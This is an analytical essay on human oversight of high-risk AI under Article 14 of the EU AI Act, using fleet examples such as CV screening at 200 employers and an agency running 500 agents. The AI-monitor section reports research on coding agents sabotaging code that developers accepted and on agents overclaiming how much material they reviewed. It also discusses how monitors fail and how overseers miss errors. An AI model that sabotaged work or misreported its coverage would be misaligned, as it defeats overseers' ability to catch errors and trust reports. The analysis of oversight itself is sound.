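Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, groups the Act's requirements under three features of effective oversight in her 2026 commentary on Article 14. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* summarises these as the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system, and their working environment. Authority and comprehension correspond closely to the abilities in Article 14(4). The Act covers the working environment in the least detail, through the deployer's duty to provide support.

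Fink also warns that "human in the loop" can refer to an engineer at the training stage, an official who reviews individual outputs, or someone who can stop the system, and that each role demands different things. She doubts that people are good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs. They are better at giving an affected person a hearing. For a fleet, this suggests that a recruiter at each employer can reasonably hear a rejected applicant's case but is poorly placed to find a small statistical bias.

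Sterz and colleagues give a more exact definition. An overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The table matches these conditions to the nearest provisions of the Act and applies them to one recruiter in the screening example.

| Condition | Nearest provision | One rejected applicant in Lyon | The difference across 200 employers |
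|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | 14(4)(d) and (e); "authority" in 26(2) | Can reverse the rejection | Can change nothing outside Lyon |
| Epistemic access | 14(4)(a) to (c); "competence" in 26(2) | Sees the CV and the score | Sees no other employer's results |
| Self-control | 14(4)(b), (d) and (e) | Depends on attention and workload | No help without power and knowledge |
| Fitting intentions | Almost none | May conflict with hiring targets | No help without power and knowledge |

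Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. The paper's example of losing it is a person watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that their attention inevitably wanders. Its example of conflicting intentions is an HR manager whose job is to invite only the best candidates but who may also be responsible for reducing unfairness. The only way to reduce it may be to invite candidates whose applications look weaker.

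They also take moral responsibility to consist of causal power, knowledge and self-control together. On their account, the Lyon recruiter is therefore not responsible for the difference across the fleet, which matters if someone later tries to blame the recruiter for it. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

They note that their definition can apply to roles other than the overseer's. An analyst at the provider who has results from all 200 employers and the power to change the design could meet all the conditions for the fleet-wide difference. But Article 26(2) requires deployers to appoint overseers, and Article 14 does not require the provider to appoint one of its own.

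Corrêa and colleagues draw from the literature three fairness-related aims that people expect oversight to achieve: reducing bias, making sure someone is accountable, and bringing empathy into decisions. They find that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice. Besides the missing safeguard on time, they criticise how the Act divides the work. The provider chooses the oversight measures without knowing the setting in which each customer will use the system, and the deployer, who does know it, mostly carries out the provider's choices. The provider can learn from deployers after sale how well the measures work, but the Act does not oblige the two to cooperate before first use.

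They also object that Article 14 deals mainly with technical measures and does not mention organisational ones, which leaves too much to the individual overseer. This objection is somewhat overstated, because Article 26(1) expressly requires deployers to take organisational measures. Finally, they criticise the Act for treating transparency as purely helpful. People often take an explanation as a general sign that a system is competent, without engaging with its content, and so may trust a malfunctioning system more.

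In a fleet, the provider's choice of interface can create the same weakness in human oversight at every deployer. If the tool displays its score before the recruiter has read the CV, recruiters at all 200 employers form their judgement with the score in view. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that deployers have overseers make their own assessment before consulting the output, but note that a provider's design can make this impossible. Overseers at 200 companies are likely to make similar mistakes if they all work from the same screen, so they probably don't amount to 200 independent safeguards.

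### Stop buttons and safe states for agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over AI agents. It assumes that a person can follow what the system is doing in real time, and that it is technically feasible to halt the system or reverse its actions. But agents may act too fast to follow and may hand work to other agents. If a kill switch is triggered by certain events, someone must specify those events in advance, which is difficult for a system that works in unfamiliar situations. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has taken irreversible actions.

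The objection about irreversible actions is the more serious one for Article 14. A person doesn't need a list of triggering events to press a stop button, but does need a reason to press it and must notice the trouble in time. Stopping a recruitment agent, however, does not recall the rejections it has already emailed or restore the interview places it has given to other candidates. The provider could change the design, for instance by holding rejections for two days before sending them. This would make the agent slower, and Gardhouse and colleagues observe that effective oversight may undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own.

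It is also unclear what the button should stop in a fleet. Paragraph 4(e) refers to "the system", and an agency with 3,000 agents might have one button for each agent, one for all of them, or both. Individual buttons are of little use against an error that all the agents share. A single button would halt 3,000 searches at different stages. Software would have screened the early applicants for a job and a recruiter would screen the later ones, which may not be a safe state for the applicants.

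System providers also depend on information about the model inside their product. Gardhouse and colleagues think the information that model providers must disclose is too general to support close oversight of agents. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as a systemic risk but does not discuss model-level oversight protocols or emergency stops.

### How to test for compliance

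*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods for deciding whether an oversight arrangement is effective. At one end, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that overseers have been trained on the system's limits and told about their tendency to trust it too much, and that there is a stop button. At the other end, researchers run an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set time, and measure whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the right decisions.

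Checklists take little effort, and regulators already use them. The law firm DLA Piper describes one from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions. It covers items such as escalation procedures, logs, performance indicators, appeals and analysis of what caused a failure. DLA Piper warns that a policy document can keep a person "in the loop" while the workflow gives that person little time, information or authority. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible. They also expect companies to remain unsure whether they comply, especially small businesses that lack the resources for an AI compliance department.

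An experiment tests whether oversight works, but it needs specialists in human behaviour, and its results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often a company would have to repeat it, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

The case for experiments is stronger with a fleet, because the design duty in Article 14 falls on the provider, and the provider of the screening tool could spread the cost of one study over 200 customers. It might give recruiters from several countries a set of applications with planted errors and compare how many errors they catch with two versions of the interface. The study would not remove the differences between workplaces, but neither would having 200 employers run the same checklist.

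But the experiment would have to match the kind of error. Planting mistakes in individual files tests how well people catch individual mistakes. To find out whether overseers can detect a small bias, the provider would have to build one into thousands of simulated decisions and see whether anyone notices it on the monitoring screen. The researchers would also have to define bias, and Langer and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

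### The draft standard and the promised guidelines

The harmonised standards are supposed to turn much of this into testable requirements, but the number of the one on oversight has changed. According to Nannini and colleagues, a single draft, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and human oversight in early 2026. The standards bodies have since split it. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), now numbered prEN 18229-1, covers only logging. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry lists transparency as Part 2.

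Part 3 of the draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, now covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, with public comments open until 7 October. Nannini and colleagues report that the European standards bodies plan to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote at this stage, and aim to finish in the last quarter of 2026. Even a finished standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has cited it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

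The table of contents that DIN publishes divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. This suggests that the drafters do not expect a person to check every output before it takes effect. Retrospective review is the natural place to compare rejection rates between groups. Other headings cover overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, which is close to what Gardhouse and colleagues say about agents. No heading refers to several deployers of one system or to comparing them.

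The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk. According to the draft, further guidelines will help companies comply with the high-risk requirements and with the duties of providers and deployers. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported the same plan on 19 May. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the classification draft treats human oversight as a condition of complying with the high-risk rules.

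Until the harmonised standards arrive, companies can use the recommendations on human oversight from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). A draft international guide, DIN's *Information technology* (2025), was also open for comment until February 2026. Neither document gives a provider the presumption of compliance.

Sterz and colleagues note that even with a harmonised standard, courts hearing a dispute would still have to examine whether the particular oversight measures meet the general requirement of effectiveness in Article 14(1). A screening provider that had followed prEN 18229-3 in full would start with the presumption in its favour, but a claimant could try to rebut it by showing that none of the 200 overseers had any means of noticing the bias.

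## How many instances a person can oversee

The Act sets no ratio of instances to overseers, so any limit has to be based on how many actions a person has time to check and on evidence about human attention. In the CV-screening example, one recruiter could read every application an employer receives, but someone in charge of 500 busy agents could check fewer than one action in a hundred. Experiments show that people miss many errors in work they have just looked at, so a person can look at more cases than they can effectively oversee.

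### Four ways to oversee

An overseer can approve each action before it takes effect, handle only the cases the software flags, review a sample of actions afterwards, or set limits in advance on what the software may do.

| Method | Can catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A bad action before it does harm | Errors that look reasonable one at a time, and more of them as the overseer tires |
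| Handling flagged exceptions | Cases that the software scores as doubtful or that match a rule | Confident mistakes that raise no flag |
| Reviewing samples | Common faults, with an estimate of how common they are | Rare faults, and harm that nobody can undo |
| Setting limits in advance | Forbidden actions, however many agents attempt them | Harmful actions that stay inside the limits |

Suppose an AI recruitment agent misreads a nurse's licence and decides to reject her. A recruiter who reviews every rejection before it is sent can stop it. If the recruiter reviews only low-confidence cases, the rejection goes out, because the agent assigned high confidence to its reading. Reviewing a monthly sample would reveal the fault if it affected one nurse in twenty, but probably not if it affected one in five thousand. In either case, this nurse's rejection would already have been sent. A rule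 that no agent may reject anyone on licensing grounds would prevent every such rejection, but only if someone had anticipated the problem.

Existing automation uses several of these methods. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of public templates for the automation tool n8n, distinguishes three designs. In the first, the model's output triggers an outside action directly. In the second, the action goes ahead only if a programmed condition is met. In the third, a person has to approve it.

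### Two workloads

At three minutes a case, reviewing 5,000 applications takes each employer 250 hours a year, or about five hours a week. One recruiter can do that alongside other work. The total for all 200 employers is 50,000 hours, roughly 30 full-time jobs, but no single company has to staff all of it. An advantage of assigning oversight to deployers is that each new customer brings its own overseer, so the capacity for case review grows with the fleet.

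That advantage disappears when one deployer runs the whole fleet. If a recruitment agency has 500 AI agents and each takes 40 actions an hour, the fleet takes 20,000 actions an hour. An overseer who checks one action every 30 seconds can check 120 an hour, or 0.6% of the total. To check them all, the agency would need 167 overseers working at once, about one for every three agents.

Reviewing only exceptions helps if the agents flag few enough actions. If each exception takes 30 seconds, one overseer can keep up as long as the agents flag no more than 0.6% of their actions. If each takes three minutes, the limit falls to 0.1%. A threshold that flagged 1% would produce 200 exceptions an hour, and even at 30 seconds each the backlog would grow by 80 an hour. The agency would be tempted to flag fewer actions because it was short of staff, regardless of the risk to applicants.

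Sampling has a different weakness, which is that it finds rare errors slowly. If one action in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the agents make 20 such errors an hour. An overseer who checks 120 random actions an hour would find one about every eight hours, while the agents would make about 160 in that time. Sampling is better suited to measuring common faults. If 5% of actions were wrong, the 960 random checks made in eight hours would usually put the estimate within about 1.5 percentage points of the true rate.

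These figures overstate the problem because they treat all actions alike. A recruitment agent mostly opens files and looks things up. If only one action in 40 is a decision about an applicant, there are 500 decisions an hour. Five people could check those at 30 seconds each, or 25 people at three minutes each. Checking only these decisions would save the agency a lot of labour, but its overseers could miss an earlier mistake, such as a misread file, that makes the final decision look sound.

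A deployer cannot work out how many overseers to hire from accuracy figures alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On 5,000 applications, that difference would mean 480 more reviews, or 24 hours of a recruiter's time at three minutes per review.

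The agency with 500 agents is also more extreme than most deployments researchers have studied. The same paper cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### What reviewers miss

The calculations assume that an overseer who looks at an error will recognise it. The medical evidence suggests that people often fail to do so when the AI has already given an answer.

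Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for torn knee ligaments in 200 MRI scans. In this randomised crossover study, every clinician read the scans both with and without an AI diagnosis, in random order and 14 days apart. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. But the clinicians made 290 errors with the AI's help, and the researchers attributed 132 (45.5%) to automation bias, meaning that the clinician was right without the AI but agreed with its wrong diagnosis.

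The 45.5% is a share of the remaining errors, not of all readings. The 132 cases made up 1.7% of the 8,000 readings, and the AI corrected a clinician's mistake in 833 others. A more useful figure for judging oversight is that clinicians gave up the right answer about a quarter of the time when the AI was wrong and they had been right unaided. Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since clinicians also occasionally went from right to wrong when the AI was right.

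The researchers had shown the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses beforehand and told them not to rely on the system completely. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the system had misled them.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, calls this result a failure of Article 14(4)(b), the provision on awareness of automation bias. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, says the provision anticipates such failures but cannot prevent them. That goes too far, because the study did not test an oversight arrangement designed to comply with the Act, and the clinicians did better with the AI than without it. The study does show that a warning is not enough. Bauer's stronger point is that authorities can check procedure, such as whether an overseer received training, much more easily than they can check whether that person can still override the software when it is wrong.

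Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and was wrong unusually often, so the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

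Hiring has less evidence of this kind. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based preselection of job applicants, found that decision quality depended on how intensively people verified the AI's output. The three minutes in the CV example therefore only set aside time for checking. A recruiter who reads the score first and then looks for reasons to agree with it could spend all three minutes without checking anything.

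### Supervising several agents at once

The experiment closest to overseeing a fleet comes from programming. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. Most ran two to four at once, and three was the most common number. The most anyone had run in an ordinary setup was eight, although one developer also described sending small, isolated jobs to 20 cloud sessions. Even at this scale, developers failed to notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, and lost track of which agent was doing what.

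The researchers then built a planning tool and dashboard and tested it on 16 developers, who each worked with and without it. With the tool, they completed 63% more tasks in the same time and supervised one more agent on average at their busiest, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. These gains do not show that the developers caught more of the agents' errors.

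A person cannot read everything that even one coding agent writes. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, while an average adult reads about five.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors people catch when they supervise one agent. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

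Detection also depended on the preceding task. Participants caught half the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but 9% when one correct task came in between, though the 9% is based on only 11 tasks. If the pattern holds more widely, overseers of a reliable system will be least alert when a rare error occurs.

In the same experiment, advanced programmers caught 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An employer choosing a "competent" overseer for a hiring tool might therefore do better with an experienced recruiter than with the person who knows the software best. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Feedback may have helped, though practice could explain some of the gain.

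Interviews suggest that developers take the same shortcuts at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers configured agents before starting, planned the work with them, watched them run and reviewed the results. They found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, the same assumption that made the hidden defects easy to miss. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers settle for "efficient, not perfect, oversight".

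In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame poor oversight more on the design of agents than on the people who use them. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Agents also generate plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them. Over time, people who delegate their work lose the skills needed to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction at important decisions, and deployers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them ways to keep using their skills.

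This is a position paper that draws on other people's experiments, and it shares an author with the interview study it cites. The experiments above strongly support its argument about short-term inattention. Testing its claim that overseeing agents erodes skill would require following the same people for months, which those experiments do not do. Rotating overseers could also cause problems in a fleet, because a newcomer may not notice that an agent's behaviour has changed over the past few months.

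A deployer can't easily tell when it has more agents than its staff can oversee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines "oversight saturation" as the point at which agents produce more than people can properly review. It warns that saturation can begin long before any particular failure gets past reviewers. A deployer that waits for a scandal before hiring more overseers may therefore have been short of them for some time.

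A person who works closely with one agent can still improve its output a great deal, even if they could do little for 500 agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which people who reviewed and steered an agent as it worked got better results than the agent did alone.

### Anticipatory oversight

Of the four methods, only setting limits in advance has a workload that does not grow directly with the number of actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this method into a philosophical account. In its example, an agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a research leader. She loses the benefit of delegating if she approves every action, but if she only reviews patterns afterwards, she may learn too late that the agent has been declining most students who wanted supervision,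 each time for a sensible reason.

They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out:

- the purposes of the work;
- what the agent may and may not do;
- the considerations it should weigh, such as her duty to her students;
- the conditions under which it must hand a case back to her.

She then inspects the agent's work and revises the agenda, and the cycle repeats. The hand-back conditions keep ordinary intervention available, so the method supplements the other three.

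For this to work, the software must be able to represent the agenda as reasons with exceptions, rather than a flat list of rules. It must let the person compare the agent's record with the agenda, including across many actions. It must also deliver revisions to the agent reliably and soon enough to affect its next round of work.

Baum and colleagues map these requirements onto the abilities that Article 14(4) lists. Being able to inspect the record corresponds to monitoring in point (a), and expressing the agenda as reasons helps overseers interpret output, as in point (c). Being able to revise the agenda, together with technical safeguards such as automatic tripwires, helps them override and stop the system, as in points (d) and (e).

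They map nothing to point (b), on automation bias. This omission is significant because someone inspecting the records of an agent that has behaved well for months has little reason to read them closely. The match with point (d) is also loose. Point (d) is about a person's power to reverse a particular decision, but a revised agenda only changes future ones, so the deployer still needs the hand-back conditions and an ordinary override.

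One agenda can govern 500 agents as easily as one, which is attractive for a fleet, but any mistake in it also reaches all 500. Inspection does not scale the same way, and Baum and colleagues say that a system producing a million justifications no human can read would fail their test. They leave open how to inspect at high volume, when overseers lose vigilance, and whether a deployer that writes its own agenda might substantially modify the system and so become its provider.

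Baum and colleagues limit the account to one person supervising one or more agents. It would need further work to cover several people who share oversight, agents that negotiate with one another, or a "principal" that is an institution. Fleets usually involve at least one of these. The recruitment agency is a company, its overseers would probably work in shifts, and the CV tool has overseers at 200 separate employers. Baum and colleagues think the control method itself could accommodate several people, and that the difficulty is working out who is responsible. The agency could therefore use the method, but would have to look elsewhere for how to divide responsibility among its staff.

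They also think that current agents do not appear to meet the three requirements, and conclude that high-risk deployments which depend on them should wait. In their view, whether going ahead would breach Article 14 depends on the case. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, would instead widen what an agent may do gradually, and only where there is evidence that its authority is bounded, that people can detect its failures and that it can recover safely. They add that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective.

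### AI monitors

Another remedy is to have a second AI system read all 20,000 actions an hour and pass the suspicious ones to a person. The overseer would still be human, as Article 14 requires, but would review cases much more likely to need attention.

A monitor could help the overseer find many more errors. Suppose again that 20 of the 20,000 actions an hour are seriously wrong, and that the monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would send the overseer 18 real errors and about 200 false alarms an hour. About one in twelve flagged actions would be seriously wrong, compared with one in 1,000 under random checking. The overseer could still check only 120 of the 218 flags, but those would contain about ten of the 20 errors, whereas random checking would find about one error every eight hours.

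Some evidence from medicine supports the idea. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* reports a simulation in which a second model withheld the main model's poor predictions from the person making the decision. The combination could outperform people working alone. Withholding predictions helped when the person was better than the main model, but showing all of them was preferable when the main model was better. Wang and colleagues estimated that withholding the least reliable AI diagnoses would have reduced automation bias in their knee study by 41.7%. They calculated this by recombining the clinicians' existing answers rather than running a new trial.

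The main objection to AI monitors is that they can fail in the same way as the agents they watch. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, accept that agents exceed what a responsible person can supervise, but argue that AI monitors face the same risks. If the monitor and the recruitment agents both treat a career break as a sign of weakness, the monitor will approve the agents' rejections of applicants who took one. Blycha and colleagues prefer to have software check each agent's legal permissions before the agent acts, which is another way of setting limits in advance. They list empirical validation of this scheme as an open question.

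AI reviewers can also misreport how much they have reviewed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes 1,200 runs in which an agent reviewed a body of material, working alone in half the runs and with the help of other agents in the rest. Agents with help read more of the material, but when a review was incomplete, the report could still mislead readers about how much it covered.

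People can also ignore a monitor's correct warnings. Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

These objections weaken the case for AI monitors but do not defeat it. A monitor does not have to be flawless to help, provided it makes different mistakes from the agents. An agency can make this more likely by using a different underlying model and giving the monitor records of what actually happened. Zhu and Cai similarly say that verification should compare the observed result with the task, rather than rely on asking the same model whether it succeeded.

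The agency would also have to check the monitor, and random sampling is a slow way to do it. In the example above, the monitor misses two errors among nearly 20,000 unflagged actions an hour. An overseer who checked 30 of those actions an hour would find a missed error about once every 330 hours. Planting known errors would be faster, but it would test the monitor only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant and that can be recognized from a single case.

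## Errors that show only in the total

Human reviewers and AI monitors mostly look for actions that are wrong in themselves. An aggregate error is small or invisible in each case, or at each deployer, but serious in total. The extra rejections in the CV-screening example are an aggregate error. Whether an overseer can notice one depends mostly on how many cases the deployer handles and how evenly the error is spread.

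### Three kinds of aggregate error

Some aggregate errors consist of many small, unrelated mistakes. Suppose the screening tool misreads a date in one CV in 1,000, at random. Each employer would have about five misread CVs a year, and all 200 would have 1,000. The total is large, but if the tool misreads an applicant's CV at one employer, it will probably read it correctly at the next.

Correlated errors occur when many instances make the same mistake because they share a model, data or design. If ten employers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same software and it misjudges her the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. The bias in the CV example is a correlated error because the same design biases decisions in the same direction at all 200 employers.

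Errors can also arise when systems react to one another, even if each does what its owner intended. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss within the hour. According to a joint report by the US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a large investor was using an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Prices began to recover after the exchange paused futures trading for five seconds. US prosecutors later also blamed a British trader's fake orders. A person watching only the selling program would have seen it follow its instructions.

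Fuel prices in Germany may be a slower example. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu inferred from pricing patterns which petrol stations had adopted pricing software from 2017. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it, which suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other. A manager overseeing the software at one station would have seen healthy profits and had no reason to intervene, while drivers paid more.

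Share trading and fuel pricing are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but hiring is, and it could develop a similar loop. If applicants use agents to send out more applications, employers' screening tools may reject a larger share of them, and the applicants' agents may respond by applying to even more jobs. The total results from one screening tool would show the rising rejection rate but not its cause. Finding the cause would require records from both employers and applicants, in chronological order.

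### The screening example in numbers

At each employer, the tool rejects 72% of the 500 minority applicants and 70% of the 4,500 equally qualified others. To judge whether a two-point gap could be chance, a statistician would compare it with its standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by luck alone:

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 500 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 4,500) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

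The gap divided by its standard error is called z, and here it is about 0.9. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by luck about one time in 20. The employer's figures are well short of that. Combining data from several employers reduces the standard error:

| Employers combined | Standard error (points) | z for a two-point gap | Chance that a year's data show a significant gap |
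|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 16% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 47% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 81% |
| 200 | 0.15 | 13 | Practically 100% |

Across all 200 employers, chance is not a plausible explanation for the 2,000 extra rejections a year, although none of the 200 overseers has been negligent. In a typical year, about 35 employers would find that minority applicants had done slightly better than the others. Only someone who can combine the employers' data can reliably detect the fault. An employer alone would need about nine years of records for an 80% chance of detecting it, but the Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

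A provider can combine the data without collecting every applicant's file. If all 200 employers ran the test on their own figures, about 31 would find a significant gap to the disadvantage of minority applicants and probably none would find the reverse. With an unbiased tool, about five would find a significant gap in each direction. A provider that received all 200 results could tell the biased tool from an unbiased one, but a provider that heard only from a single worried employer could not.

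Bias is easier to detect when it is concentrated. If, in the example, only the 50 employers that turn on the career-gap filter produce extra rejections, the difference at each is eight points and z is about 4. Any of them could find the problem in its own data, provided it records ethnicity and makes the comparison.

Bias among human recruiters seems closer to the concentrated pattern. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which US employers called back black applicants an average of 2.1 percentage points less often than white ones, with wide differences between employers. According to *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), 21% of the firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias. If all the firms switched to one slightly biased tool, the average gap might stay the same while no firm stood out as especially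 biased.

Combining the data can also introduce errors. Suppose one employer rejects 60% of applicants and another rejects 80%, and neither treats minority applicants differently. If four-fifths of the minority applicants apply to the stricter employer, while the others split evenly, the combined rejection rates are 76% for minority applicants and 70% for the others. The analyst therefore has to compare the groups within each employer before averaging the gaps.

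With a million applications, a gap of 0.3 points would also be statistically significant. The test shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but somebody still has to decide whether it is large enough to matter and whether it is justified.

### The same person rejected everywhere

These figures assume that every application comes from a different person. If each person instead applied to ten of the 200 employers for similar jobs, and the tool gave the same result each time, the 2,000 extra rejections would fall on 200 people, each of whom would lose ten chances. The evidence would also be weaker, because the million applications would come from only 100,000 people. For the whole fleet, z would drop from 13 to about 4.

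In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that this repetition is the moral problem. In their view, a manager who arbitrarily interviews only people who enjoy puns does not wrong the applicants she turns down, because they have no general right to a sensible decision from a private employer. But when one system replaces a thousand managers who each had their own quirks, a person it misjudges may lose access to a large share of the available jobs, which they call systemic exclusion. This can happen even if the system passes the standard tests of fairness between groups. Creel and Hellman would make the decisions less uniform, for example by adding randomness, rather than try to remove every arbitrary criterion.

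Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) reach a similar position in *Algorithmic Pluralism* by treating a widely used screening tool as a "bottleneck" that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. They judge a bottleneck partly by its legitimacy (whether it selects people for good reasons) and partly by its severity (how many people and opportunities it affects, and how strictly). A severe bottleneck can violate equal opportunity even if its reasons are good, so a more accurate tool would only partly address their concern.

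Bommasani and colleagues measure what they call outcome homogenization by dividing the share of people who get a bad result from every decision-maker by the share expected if the bad results were unrelated. If ten employers each reject 70% of applicants independently, all ten will reject about 2.8%. If the ten use identical software and criteria, the figure is 70%, and the measure is about 25. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. The measure does not separate unfair rejections from deserved ones, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that some people are justifiably rejected everywhere.

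They then tested whether shared components increase the overlap. Using credit and census data, they trained models for several prediction tasks, either on the same people's records or on different records from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally failed more of the same people, although their error rates were almost identical to those of the other models. An audit of accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

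Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects. For photographs, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than models built on a shared one, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. For text, the overlap depended on how developers adapted the shared model, and was greatest when they left it unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. A hiring tool and a credit-scoring tool built on the same model may therefore make the same mistakes, but this can't be assumed without testing.

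In the census data, the overlap was consistently greater for individuals than for racial groups. Comparing rejection rates between groups could therefore reveal no problem even if every employer rejected the same people. Finding those people would require linking each person's applications across employers, which is far more intrusive than adding up 200 sets of totals.

### How a better tool can lead to worse hiring

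A shared tool can also harm the employers that use it, even if it is unbiased and more accurate than their own recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this for a simple market in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Two firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each can use its own recruiter's ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both.

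The theorem holds under two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must still be better, on average, than the second candidate in that ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does, even though both firms would hire better people if both kept their recruiters.

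For a small example, take three candidates who would be worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. In the Mallows model, one of the models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Under that model, the average value of a firm's hire is:

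| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, each gets 6.18, compared with 6.21 when they use separate recruiters. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% of the time with recruiters. A second recruiter judges the candidates afresh and sometimes hires a good one whom the first underrated, but a shared algorithm ranks that candidate too low both times.

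The loss in this example is under 0.5%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case where it is about 4%, but also show that sharing an algorithm makes no difference under another standard model of ranking errors. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, both firms gain from sharing it. This matters for oversight because an employer could test the tool against its own recruiter, correctly conclude that the tool was better, and still see no sign of the collective loss.

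### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan has since co-written a defence of algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, April 2026) separates the exclusion argument into several claims and rejects each one.

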